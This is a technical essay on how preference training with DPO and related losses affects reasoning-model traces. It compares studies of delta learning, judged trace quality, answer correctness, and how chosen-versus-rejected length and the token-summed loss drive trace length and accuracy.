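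| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a judge model) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |

The programming gains are large at both sizes. The AIME gains are less certain because each year's competition has only 30 problems, so five points is one and a half problems. Still, the team averaged 32 attempts at each problem, and all four AIME scores rose. At the larger size, the biggest gain was on AlpacaEval, where a judge model picks the better chat answer, so training improved the impression answers make as well as their correctness.

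In the ten-test comparison, the chosen model scored 25 points higher than the rejected model on IFEval, yet DPO on their traces made the Olmo model worse at following instructions. The gap on BigBench-Hard, a broad set of reasoning tasks, was 49 points, and the development model's score fell there too, by about one point. A large gap in ability between two models therefore doesn't guarantee that a third model will gain that ability from their traces.

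Two further results suggest that the Olmo model learned some reasoning. DPO also increased the number of AIME problems the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. If DPO had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, this number should hardly have changed. The gains also survived later training. After 1,000 steps of outcome reinforcement learning, a model that had first been trained with DPO averaged 74.1 and one that had not averaged 71.9, in a single run of each.

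### What the gap contains

Higher scores don't show which differences between two traces the model learned from. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of reasoning traces for mathematics problems. They mostly used pairs for 16,500 problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

Preference training on weak traces can improve a strong reasoning model. In one experiment, the chosen traces came from s1-7B, which solves 18.5% of AIME 2024 problems, while Nemotron-8B, the model being trained, solves 61.0%. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate those traces made it worse. Training it with DPO to prefer them to traces from the even weaker s1-3B improved it, by about as much as training it to prefer correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 to incorrect ones. This is good evidence for delta learning on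 reasoning traces, because the chosen traces came from a much weaker model and nobody had checked their answers.

The team then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected traces and took the chosen traces from stronger models, up to Nemotron-49B. As the gap between the two models grew, scores on mathematics barely changed, but scores on science questions and programming, which the training problems didn't cover, rose steadily. The team suggests that Nemotron-8B was already so good at mathematics that there was little left to gain.

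To see what else changed, they had a judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate traces from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The last two columns give the average lead of the chosen traces over those of s1-3B, for the weakest and the strongest chosen model:

| Quality | What the judge looked for | s1-7B | Nemotron-49B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Uses the problem's values and conditions and invents none | 1.06 | 1.77 |
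| Strategy coherence | The overall plan suits the problem | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| Step coherence | Each step follows from the one before | 0.96 | 2.08 |
| Computational precision | No slips in arithmetic or algebra | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Signal-to-noise | Little repetition, digression or commentary | 0.53 | 1.34 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the widening gap in quality explains the gains outside mathematics. The numbers fit that conclusion, but all five gaps widened together, so it is impossible to tell from them which one mattered, or whether something else that grows with model size caused the gains. The fifth quality is also partly a matter of style, because the judge deducted points for "excessive meta-commentary", which could describe many of the filler sentences and some of the marker words in long traces.

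The next experiment ranked the pairs by the gap between their two traces in each quality and trained on only the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. In each pair, s1-32B wrote the chosen trace and s1-3B wrote the rejected one. Training on the top 1,000 pairs improved accuracy by up to 2 points on the easier mathematics tests and 2.3 on the harder ones. Training on 5,000 pairs roughly matched training on all 16,500. On the harder tests, the full set gave 60% accuracy, and every set of 5,000 came within 0.65 points. Selecting by step coherence gave the best or nearly the best results most consistently.

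This result is what we would expect if a model learns mainly from differences in how sound the steps are. But no model was trained on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, so perhaps any 5,000 would have done as well. Ettinger and colleagues found with their chat model that adding preference data stops helping after a point and can even hurt, so it isn't surprising in itself that a third of a dataset matched the whole. The evidence for step coherence in particular is even weaker. The top 1,000 pairs selected by step coherence and by strategy coherence overlapped by 87%, so the two runs trained on mostly the same examples.

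### When the chosen answer is wrong

Two wrong answers can still make a useful pair. In the earlier example, the correct count of whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5 is 47. One trace adds 33 and 20 and answers 53, counting the multiples of 15 twice. Another subtracts the multiples of 15 but counts seven of them instead of six, and answers 46. An answer checker would give both traces 0, but a pair that prefers the second can teach the model to subtract the overlap. Geng and colleagues describe earlier work in which Yao and colleagues used such pairs, preferring the less wrong of two wrong answers, and found gains on a knowledge puzzle and on writing biographies.

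Lee and colleagues tested how much correctness matters by training on preference pairs with all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Nemotron-4B wrote all the traces, for the same 3,500 problems. Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1% on seven mathematics tests before training. Afterwards, its average ranged from 71.9% with pairs of two wrong answers to 73.0% with pairs that preferred the right answer to the wrong one. Even pairs that preferred the wrong answer to the right one produced a gain.

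On science tests, the combinations scored between 56.6% and 57.3%, and the two with a wrong answer on the rejected side did slightly better. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may carry over to new subjects better than learning to imitate correct solutions, but the differences are too small to be reliable evidence for this.

They infer from the mathematics scores that correctness is not the main signal and that much of the signal must lie in the quality of the reasoning. If the gains are real, the first conclusion follows, because a model that learned mainly from correctness should get worse when the labels favour wrong answers. The second conclusion doesn't follow, since the traces in a pair can differ in many ways besides correctness and quality.

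The result is also hard to explain on the reasoning view. Lee and colleagues sorted these traces by their final answers and report no quality scores. But a trace that reaches the right answer will usually contain better reasoning than one by the same model that doesn't, so preferring the wrong answer should mean preferring worse reasoning on average. If the quality gap drives learning, these pairs should have made the model worse, but they helped. Reversing the labels did make the model worse in Geng and colleagues' experiment. Pairs of correct traces from one model also helped Lee and colleagues' model, though there is no reason to expect a consistent quality gap between such traces.

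Something that doesn't depend on the labels may have raised all four scores. Judging by the sizes of the seven test sets, random variation in the model's answers could shift such an average by up to about 0.7 points. All four results also share one baseline, so an unluckily low score for the untrained model would make every combination look helpful. The team also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each training run, which would favour every trained model over the untrained one if they chose checkpoints using the same tests. A run with random labels would show how much of the gain comes from such effects.

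### Length, repetition and format

Neither Geng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues control for length, and Lee and colleagues do not report how long their traces are. Geng and colleagues report average lengths that count against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model gains by learning to write more. In their best dataset, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. In the official Tülu 3 data the averages were almost equal, at 444 and 441, and training on those pairs raised the overall score by nearly six points.

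But the lengths suggest another explanation. Geng and colleagues think the rejected responses were longer because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the token limit. Training a model to prefer the other response then teaches it to avoid this repetition. That could raise its test scores, since a response that never finishes gives no answer, but it wouldn't make any reasoning step more valid. The same could happen with long traces, where a 0.6-billion-parameter model has thousands of tokens in which to get stuck.

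Format could matter in a similar way. Geng and colleagues read through their pairs and found some in which the larger model worked through a problem and the smaller one gave only an answer. A model that learns to write out its work will score higher on mathematics, even if it reasons no better when it does so. This is less of a concern for Olmo 3 and Nemotron-8B, which already wrote long traces before preference training.

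For Olmo 3's long traces, length may work in the opposite direction. Ettinger and colleagues found that with thinking mode off, the larger Qwen model tends to write longer answers than the smaller one, and that models trained on such pairs write more. They removed large length differences from some of their chat model's training pairs, but also observed that extra length helps on reasoning tasks. They give no length figures for the pairs of long traces, so some of the gain on AIME could come from the model working longer on each problem rather than from sounder steps.

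The judge's ratings aren't conclusive, since a fluent trace may get a high score for coherence. Du and colleagues found that judge models were poor at identifying which steps in a correct solution had influenced the answer. Checking whether one step follows from the last is easier, and GPT-OSS-120b may do it well. But a quality gap in one judge model's ratings is still not an independent measure of sound reasoning.

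### Separating soundness from style

An experiment could separate these explanations by using pairs of traces that differ in soundness but match in other easily measured features. One model would write many traces for each problem. People or a reliable checker would then mark the invalid steps without seeing any style scores. The researchers would keep pairs in which only one trace has an invalid step but both give the same final answer. The traces in each pair would also differ in length by at most a few per cent and have similar layout and similar numbers of marker words and repeated sentences.

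The researchers would train one model to prefer the sound trace and a second on the same pairs with the labels reversed. A third would train on those pairs with random labels, to measure any gain that comes from the training itself. A fourth would train on different pairs, in which both traces are equally sound but the chosen one is longer and contains more marker words. All four would attempt new problems with the same token limit, and the researchers would record accuracy, the share of invalid steps and the length of the traces. Since the gains in dispute are only a point or two, they would need to repeat each run several times.

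If comparisons teach reasoning, the first model should make fewer invalid steps and solve more problems, and the second should get worse. If they mostly teach appearance, the first model should improve no more than the one trained on random labels, and the fourth should write longer traces with more marker words. The first and fourth could also each change in the way their own pairs differ, which would mean that a model learns whichever difference the data contain.

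Matching pairs this closely would discard most of the traces, and marking invalid steps in long ones takes a lot of work. An easier test could start from Olmo 3's public preference data. Researchers could train on only the pairs whose traces are about equally long, then compare the result with training on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. If matching for length sharply reduced the gains in programming and on AIME, length would have been responsible for much of them.

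## The case that length is set by how the pairs are built

A developer who pairs a long trace with a short one can label either as chosen. If a model learns whatever difference the pairs contain, choosing the long traces should make it write more and choosing the short ones should make it write less. If the traces differ in little else, neither choice should change its accuracy much. Length would then be a separate trait that developers could increase or decrease, as Geng and colleagues did with section headings in chat answers.

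This view is easier to test than the other two, because several teams have trained reasoning models on pairs of long traces that differ mainly in length. Some teams treated the longer trace as the preferred one and others the shorter, and three of the teams started from the same model.

### Choosing the longer trace

Yang and colleagues call their method ThinkPO. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. They then applied DPO to their roughly 10,000 pairs of long DeepSeek-R1 traces and short solutions, with the long trace as the chosen one. The answers agreed in about 8,000 pairs, so correctness can't have separated the two there. The results were as follows:

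| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.8 | 83.4 | +0.7% | 5,603 | 7,568 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.7 | +33.5% | 21,579 | 23,901 |
| GPQA | 35.4 | 36.9 | +4.2% | 5,845 | 7,933 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 | 93.0 | −0.9% | 1,310 | 1,599 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 | 46.9 | +5.4% | 11,251 | 14,200 |
| Mean | 55.3 | 57.4 | +8.6% | 9,117 | 11,040 |

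The traces got longer on every test, and marker words became more frequent. The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 8.6%, which is the average of the five relative changes. Mean accuracy rose by 2.1 points, or 3.8%. Most of the 8.6% comes from AIME, where the model went from six right answers out of 30 to eight. Without AIME, the average relative change is a little over 2% and mean accuracy rises by 0.9 points.

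The team also applied ThinkPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its traces also grew on every test, but its AIME score fell, unlike the first model's, from 56.7% to 43.3%, or from 17 right answers to 13. That was enough to lower its mean accuracy over the five tests from 67.4% to 66.0%. Yang and colleagues point out that a small change looks large on a test with 30 questions, but this applies just as much to the first model's gain.

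The best evidence that ThinkPO helps comes from a third model, Bespoke-Stratos-7B, which the team tested at three sampling temperatures (settings for how random the output is). Averaged over the three temperatures, its accuracy rose on all five tests, and its mean accuracy across the tests rose from 52.4% to 54.7%. This may well be a real gain, but length isn't the only possible cause. DeepSeek-R1 is a far stronger reasoner than the model that wrote the rejected solutions, so delta learning would also predict a gain.

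Yang and colleagues also varied the size of the length gap. They trained Bespoke-Stratos-7B on three sets of 1,000 pairs, in which the chosen trace was longer by an average of 621, 1,525 or 4,758 tokens. Mean accuracy was highest with the smallest gap, at 58.2%, against 55.2% and 55.7% for the other two and 55.8% before training. If extra length were what helped, the largest gap should have done best.

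Most of the difference again comes from AIME, where the smallest gap led to eight right answers and the other two led to four and five. On the other four tests, the three means are within 0.6 points of each other. So the size of the gap had no clear effect on accuracy, although the team concludes that large gaps may hinder learning. The team reports only accuracy for these runs, so we don't know whether larger gaps produced longer traces. The three sets probably also differ in difficulty, since DeepSeek-R1 writes more on harder problems.

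### Choosing the shorter trace

Several other teams, some before ThinkPO, have made the shorter trace the chosen one, because long traces take more time and computing power to generate. An early example was Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2025. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *ChainPrune* how Moonshot built its DPO pairs. The chosen trace was the shortest correct sample for a problem. The rejected trace was either a correct sample at least 1.5 times as long or a wrong sample longer than the chosen one.

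*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), another early case, drew attention to how much reasoning models write on trivial problems. It used SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores a trace by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled two traces per problem from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and always preferred the shorter one, without checking either answer. After SimPO training on these pairs, average length fell by roughly 30 to 60%, depending on the model and the test. Accuracy fluctuated during training but didn't drop much. Wrong answers had been much longer than right ones before training, and they accounted for most of the reduction, though right answers also became 10 to 25% shorter.

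When one trace in a pair is right and the other wrong, the right one tends to be shorter. Always labelling the shorter trace as preferred will therefore often favour the right answer, even without checking correctness. That could have protected accuracy in this experiment.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, removed this link. They sampled 16 traces per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same distilled model as before, and kept only the problems the model solved all 16 times. For each problem, they labeled the shortest trace as preferred and the longest as rejected. Both traces in a pair are correct and come from the same model, so the pairs contain no signal from correctness or from a second model's habits. About 400 pairs were enough for training.

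Their training objective, Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO), starts from the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of a trace,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and the average is a geometric mean. The loss then compares the odds of the two traces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

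Suppose both traces start with an average token probability of 0.80. Their odds are both 4 to 1, so the difference in log-odds is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the chosen trace's average to 0.85 and lowers the rejected one's to 0.75, the odds become 5.7 to 1 and 3 to 1, the difference in log-odds is 0.64, and the loss falls to 0.42. Despite the method's name, the formula contains no target length and no explicit penalty for long traces, so the preference for brevity has to come from the pairs. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels should make the model write more, although Hong and colleagues didn't try that.

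On six mathematics tests, LCPO shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's traces by an average of 54%, while its mean accuracy fell from 69.5% to 69.2%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version's traces were 57% shorter, with no loss of average accuracy. The larger model's accuracy fell most on AIME 2024, from 51.5% to 48.8%.

All the training problems were in mathematics, but the larger model's traces on programming problems also became a third shorter, while accuracy went from 33.1% to 33.7%. The model still wrote more on harder problems. It used eight times as many tokens on AIME as on grade-school word problems before training, and nearly nine times as many afterwards. It seems to have shortened its traces by a similar proportion everywhere, even though it trained only on problems it found easy.

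In another run, Hong and colleagues used problems that the model had failed all 16 times, and trained it to prefer the shortest wrong trace to the longest. Although no pair contained a correct trace, the model's traces on MATH-500 became 26% shorter, and accuracy barely changed, from 92.2% to 92.0%. There were only 52 such problems, which may be why the cut was smaller.

### One model, both directions

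Yang, Hong and Pan and their colleagues all trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and tested it on MATH-500, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Team and method | What the pairs preferred | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, DPO | Long DeepSeek-R1 trace over short solution | 2,577 | 3,021 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Hong and colleagues, DPO | Shortest over longest, both right | 4,223 | 2,823 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
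| Hong and colleagues, LCPO | Shortest over longest, both right | 4,223 | 2,033 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| Hong and colleagues, LCPO | Shortest over longest, both wrong | 4,223 | 3,130 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Pan and colleagues, DPO | Kimi k1.5's recipe | 4,621 | 4,074 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Pan and colleagues, ChainPrune | Short in tokens and in steps | 4,621 | 2,643 | 92.4 | 93.0 |

In every row, trace length moved in the direction the pairs favoured. Accuracy after training stayed between 90.4% and 93.0%, although the longest traces were on average twice as long as the shortest. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

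The exception is ThinkPO's gain of 3.8 points, which Yang and colleagues present as one of their main results. But the other two teams measured the same model at over 92% before training it, which is higher than its score after ThinkPO. The teams' test settings must have differed in some way that lowered Yang and colleagues' baseline. Yang and colleagues' traces are also much shorter than the other teams', partly because their length counts exclude duplicate and malformed responses. The gain may therefore owe more to the test settings than to longer reasoning.

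Training on pairs can also make one model write less on some problems and more on others. DAST, a method by Shen and colleagues (2025), sets a token budget for each problem according to how often the model solves it, and uses that budget when ranking the traces. Hong and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model that Shen and colleagues had released and found that it wrote 35% less than the original model on grade-school problems and 15% more on AIME. Its accuracy was 0.6 points lower on both, despite the extra length on AIME.

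Reinforcement learning can also shorten traces. Arora and Zanette (2025) added a length term to the reward for correct answers. When Hong and colleagues tested the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, it wrote 42% less than the original and lost about two points of accuracy on average, compared with 0.3 for LCPO.

### When shortening costs accuracy

Shortening doesn't always preserve accuracy this well. When Pan and colleagues reproduced Kimi k1.5's recipe with plain DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on everything they tested. It fell from 54.8% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, from 90.5% to 86.9% on another mathematics competition, and from 31.3% to 17.0% on programming problems, a drop far too large to be chance. A 1.5-billion-parameter model given the same training lost almost no accuracy.

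Pan and colleagues blame the training method, although another possible explanation is that the shorter traces no longer had room for the necessary reasoning. The same model wrote both traces in each pair, and they often share much of their content, so an update that makes the long trace less probable tends to make the short one less probable too. The team tracked 1,000 pairs during DPO training, and both probabilities fell in 75% of them. In those cases, the model was partly unlearning its own correct, concise solutions. SimPO reduced the problem only slightly.

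To fix this, they add a second term to the loss that directly rewards imitating the chosen trace. With the same pairs, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 51.3% to 55.8%, and on MATH-500 from 90.4% to 92.8%. The model's correct answers on both tests were also shorter than with plain DPO. If brevity had caused the earlier drops in accuracy, making the traces even shorter should not have reversed them, so the training method looks responsible on these two tests. The team doesn't report the same comparison for programming, where accuracy fell the most.

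The joint fall in probability may not be the whole explanation. Hong and colleagues also used plain DPO on pairs of traces by the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the MATH-500 score fell by only 0.2 points. The damage may build up only with longer training, since they stopped after 50 steps, while Pan and colleagues drew their pairs from almost 10,000 problems. But training length wouldn't explain why the smaller model was not damaged.

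Pan and colleagues found another side effect, which they call pseudo-conciseness. The model writes more steps but uses fewer words in each. Training with Kimi k1.5's recipe, which selects traces by token count, shortened the model's correct answers on AIME 2024 from 7,346 tokens to 6,144. But the number of steps, counted as blocks of text separated by blank lines, rose from 253 to 306. In one of the team's examples, the sum 147 + 264 + 189 + 200, one response takes 242 tokens in 13 short steps and another takes 348 tokens in six longer ones. The correct trace with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps in only 34% of their training problems.

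This supports the view that a model learns the difference between the traces in each pair, sometimes rather literally. The developers wanted less redundant reasoning and selected for fewer tokens, and the trained model used fewer tokens.

ChainPrune, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, splits the sampled traces into steps, merges steps that mean the same thing, and looks for a correct path through the merged steps that is short in both tokens and steps. After training on these paths with the imitation term included, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.0% on MATH-500 and wrote about half as many steps as before.

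The team also used three judge models to identify bad steps, and found 58% fewer faulty steps and 66% fewer redundant ones than before training. Most of this reduction could come from the shorter traces, since a trace with half as many steps should contain about half as many bad ones even if its quality is unchanged. Redundant steps fell somewhat more than that, and faulty steps only slightly more.

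To see how closely the model follows the length of the chosen trace, Pan and colleagues repeated the training with the fifth-shortest and the tenth-shortest path as the chosen one. Correct answers on MATH-500 averaged 2,170 tokens with the shortest path, 2,376 with the fifth-shortest and 2,427 with the tenth-shortest. Accuracy was 93.0%, 92.0% and 92.6%. Longer chosen traces led to longer answers, as expected, but the model averaged 3,709 tokens before this training, so even the tenth-shortest path produced most of the reduction. The reduction seems to depend mainly on the rejected trace being longer than the chosen one, and only a little on the chosen trace's exact length.

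### Why short traces are more often right

Many of these projects start from the observation that when a model attempts the same question many times, its shorter attempts are more often correct. This seems to contradict the idea that length and accuracy are separate.

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 traces per question from four reasoning models. They then scored each model on its shortest trace for every question, on its longest, and on a random one. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on three mathematics competitions with 90 problems in total:

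| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The longest traces did badly for every model. Except with Nemotron, the shortest traces beat random ones by much less than random ones beat the longest. On a set of science questions, DeepSeek-R1-0528 did no better with its shortest trace than with a random one. So the pattern arises more because unusually long traces fail than because the shortest are especially good.

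Su and colleagues found something similar with ten samples per question. One of their two models was most accurate on its second-shortest trace for competition problems and on its fourth-shortest for grade-school ones, so a trace can also be too short. However, they stopped every trace at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong traces on the competition problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, which suggests that many were wrong because the limit cut them off before they reached an answer. Hassid and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out unfinished traces.

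Across different questions, long traces would go with wrong answers even if length had no effect, because models both write more and fail more often on harder questions. Hassid and colleagues divided the mathematics problems into thirds by how often each model solved them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third and 15,700 on the hardest. Its correct traces on hard problems were longer (14,400 tokens) than its wrong traces on easy ones (13,700).

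Both traces in a preference pair answer the same problem, which removes this source of confusion. But even for a single problem, we can't tell from the link between length and error which causes the other. Extra steps could introduce mistakes, or a model that has already made a mistake could keep writing because its results don't agree. Hong and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that reasoning models go through more trial and error on questions they end up getting wrong.

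Some long traces are also stuck repeating themselves. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) measured how often traces repeated the same sequence of four tokens. Across several models and six tests, longer traces contained more repetition, even after the team adjusted for the tendency of any long text to repeat itself more. Repetition was worst in a small Qwen model that they forced to reason in the language of the question. On one test, more than 60% of its four-token sequences were repeats, and many of its traces were endless loops. These models were reasoning in dozens of languages and the team did no pairwise training, so the amount of looping may not carry over to English mathematics. But where looping occurs, a developer can remove many tokens without removing any reasoning.

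The training experiments help separate these explanations. If length itself caused errors, training a model to write half as much should raise its accuracy about as much as picking its shortest samples does. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the shortest samples were 48% shorter than random ones and 4.5 points more accurate. LCPO shortened the traces of the 7-billion-parameter version by 54%, but mean accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The two models differ in size and the teams used different tests, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that short samples are more accurate mostly because a model writes less when an attempt is going well, and that training it to write less doesn't make more of its attempts go well.

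Hassid and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy from training on short traces, but they used imitation rather than preference pairs. They had QwQ-32B answer 1,000 questions ten times each, then trained three copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the shortest, the longest or a random trace for each question. The copy trained on the shortest traces averaged 57.9% on the mathematics competitions, compared with 56.0% for the longest and 56.3% for the random ones. Its answers were only 6% shorter than those of the random-trace copy, a much smaller reduction than preference training achieves. The shortest trace is also more likely to be right, so that copy may have scored higher because it learned from more correct solutions.

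The link between length and error also affects pairs built from an answer key. For one model that Su and colleagues studied, right answers to competition problems averaged 2,900 tokens and wrong ones 6,500, so if the right trace in each pair were marked as preferred, the preferred trace would usually also be the shorter one.

### How much the pairs decide

The training method also affects length, even when the pairs are the same. Hong and colleagues trained the same distilled model on their pairs of correct traces with LCPO and several other methods. On MATH-500, LCPO shortened the traces by 52%, plain DPO by 33%, and SimPO by 11%. Imitating the chosen traces, without using the rejected ones, shortened them by 9%. On grade-school problems, imitation shortened the traces by 52%, as much as LCPO did, but it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while LCPO raised it by about one.

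Part of this spread comes from differences in training settings. The team trained with SimPO at a tenth of the learning rate they used for DPO and LCPO, so its small effect here is weak evidence about the method. Still, every run used the same pairs. On MATH-500, those pairs determined the direction of the change in length, while its size depended on the loss function and its settings.

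## Whether added length comes from the preference data or from the loss function

Most developers don't build preference pairs to change the length of traces, yet their models often write more after training. One possible cause is the data: if the chosen responses happen to be longer, a model can learn to write more. The other is the loss function, which adds up a term for every token, so a response's length can affect its implicit reward even when training has favoured neither response per token. Developers could address the first cause by filtering the pairs and the second by changing the loss function.

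### Length differences in the data

Ettinger and colleagues measured length differences in the preference data while training Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without writing a reasoning trace. Some pairs combined an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model. In others, a GPT model judged answers from several models. Before any filtering, the chosen answer was more than 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the first group, and more than 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the second. Those are large gaps for chat answers, which are usually a few hundred tokens long.

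The team then limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. The model's answers became much shorter, but it scored lower on AIME and MATH after DPO than a version trained without the limit. The team kept the concise model because people almost always preferred it in informal tests. It also performed better after reinforcement learning, and its training had been steadier. Ettinger and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter model allowed only 8,000 tokens per response, and a model that needs fewer tokens can do more within that limit. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, had a limit of 32,000 tokens, so it may benefit less from brevity.

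The limit changed only the data, so longer chosen answers must have caused much of the extra length. The team used a version of DPO that already corrects for length by dividing each implicit reward by the number of tokens, but this doesn't stop a model from learning to write more. If rejected answers tend to stop after two paragraphs and chosen ones continue, training makes stopping there less likely, and the division only changes the size of that effect.

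Chosen responses aren't always longer. In one public dataset, they average 2,057 tokens, compared with 2,337 for the rejected ones (*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, 2025).

A small length gap between chosen and rejected answers can still have a large effect. In the data that Park and colleagues used, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 for dialogue, and 37.9 and 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, so it wasn't just copying the length of the chosen ones. Length had little or no relation to the implicit reward on the training pairs, but it explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained model wrote itself. The model had taken a slight tendency toward longer answers far beyond anything in the pairs, much as Geng and colleagues' model did with section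 headings.

### How the loss adds up tokens

The implicit reward, like the log-probability behind it, is a sum over tokens. Write $\delta_{w,t}$ for how much training has raised the log-probability of token $t$ in the chosen trace, and $\delta_{l,t}$ for the same change in the rejected one. If the traces have $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens, the gap between their implicit rewards, called the margin, is

$$m = \beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\delta_{w,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\delta_{l,t}\right).$$

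Suppose the chosen trace has 8,000 tokens, the rejected one has 3,000, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.001. This could happen if another family of models wrote both traces and the model is learning that family's general style. With β at 0.1, the chosen trace's implicit reward is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and the rejected one's is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The margin is 0.5 even though both traces gained the same amount per token, so the predicted preference rises from 50% to 62% and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. If the loss used the average change per token, both averages would be 0.001, the margin would be zero and the predicted preference would stay at 50%.

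A little algebra separates the two effects. If $\bar\delta_w$ and $\bar\delta_l$ are the average changes per token, then

$$m = \beta\left[\frac{T_w+T_l}{2}\,(\bar\delta_w-\bar\delta_l) \;+\; (T_w-T_l)\,\frac{\bar\delta_w+\bar\delta_l}{2}\right].$$

The first term compares the traces token for token. The second is zero when the traces are equally long. When the chosen trace is longer, the second term rewards any general rise in probability. In the example, the first term is zero, so the whole 0.5 comes from the second.

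If the labels are swapped, so that the chosen trace has 3,000 tokens and the rejected one 8,000, the same rise in every token's log-probability gives a margin of −0.5 and a predicted preference of 38%. Even if the chosen trace gains 0.002 per token and the rejected one 0.001, the total gains are 6 and 8, and the margin is still −0.2. The model can bring the margin back up to 0.5 by lowering the log-probability of every token in both traces by 0.001, since the longer rejected trace then loses more in total.

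Summing over tokens also affects stock phrases. Suppose "wait" appears once every hundred tokens in both traces. The 8,000-token chosen trace contains it 80 times and the 3,000-token rejected trace 30 times, so training raises the word's probability in 80 places and lowers it in 30. Filler may therefore become more common even when both traces use it at the same rate, provided the chosen trace is longer. Averaging per token would give the increases and decreases equal total weight.

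Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive DPO's sensitivity to length in another way. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each response and find

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}.$$

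A longer response is usually far less probable, so the loss has a far larger derivative with respect to its probability. Liu and colleagues infer from this that training mostly acts on the longer response. But the ratio of the two responses' derivatives overstates the effect. Training changes the model's weights, and a weight's effect on a response's probability is proportional to that probability, which cancels the ratio. The gradient for each response is then the same factor multiplied by a sum over its tokens, so the longer response gets a larger update only to the extent that its sum has more terms.

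### Separating the two causes

One way to separate the causes is to keep the pairs fixed and change the loss, then keep the loss fixed and change which side is longer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, ran a test close to this with chat answers. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The chosen answer was always the longer one in the first set and always the shorter one in the second. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each set, and on the full data, with ordinary DPO and with SamPO, their own version that removes the length term. The untrained model averaged 49.7 over five tests. After training it scored as follows:

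| Pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the chosen answers were shorter, ordinary DPO badly damaged the model, cutting its score for following exact instructions from 37.2 to 6.0. Changing only the loss, to SamPO, prevented most of this damage, so the cause was DPO's sum over tokens. The algebra suggests this happened because the model can lower the loss by making both answers less probable when the rejected answer is longer. Even with SamPO, training on these pairs left the model roughly where it started. These scores measure quality, so they don't show how much of a change in length comes from the loss.

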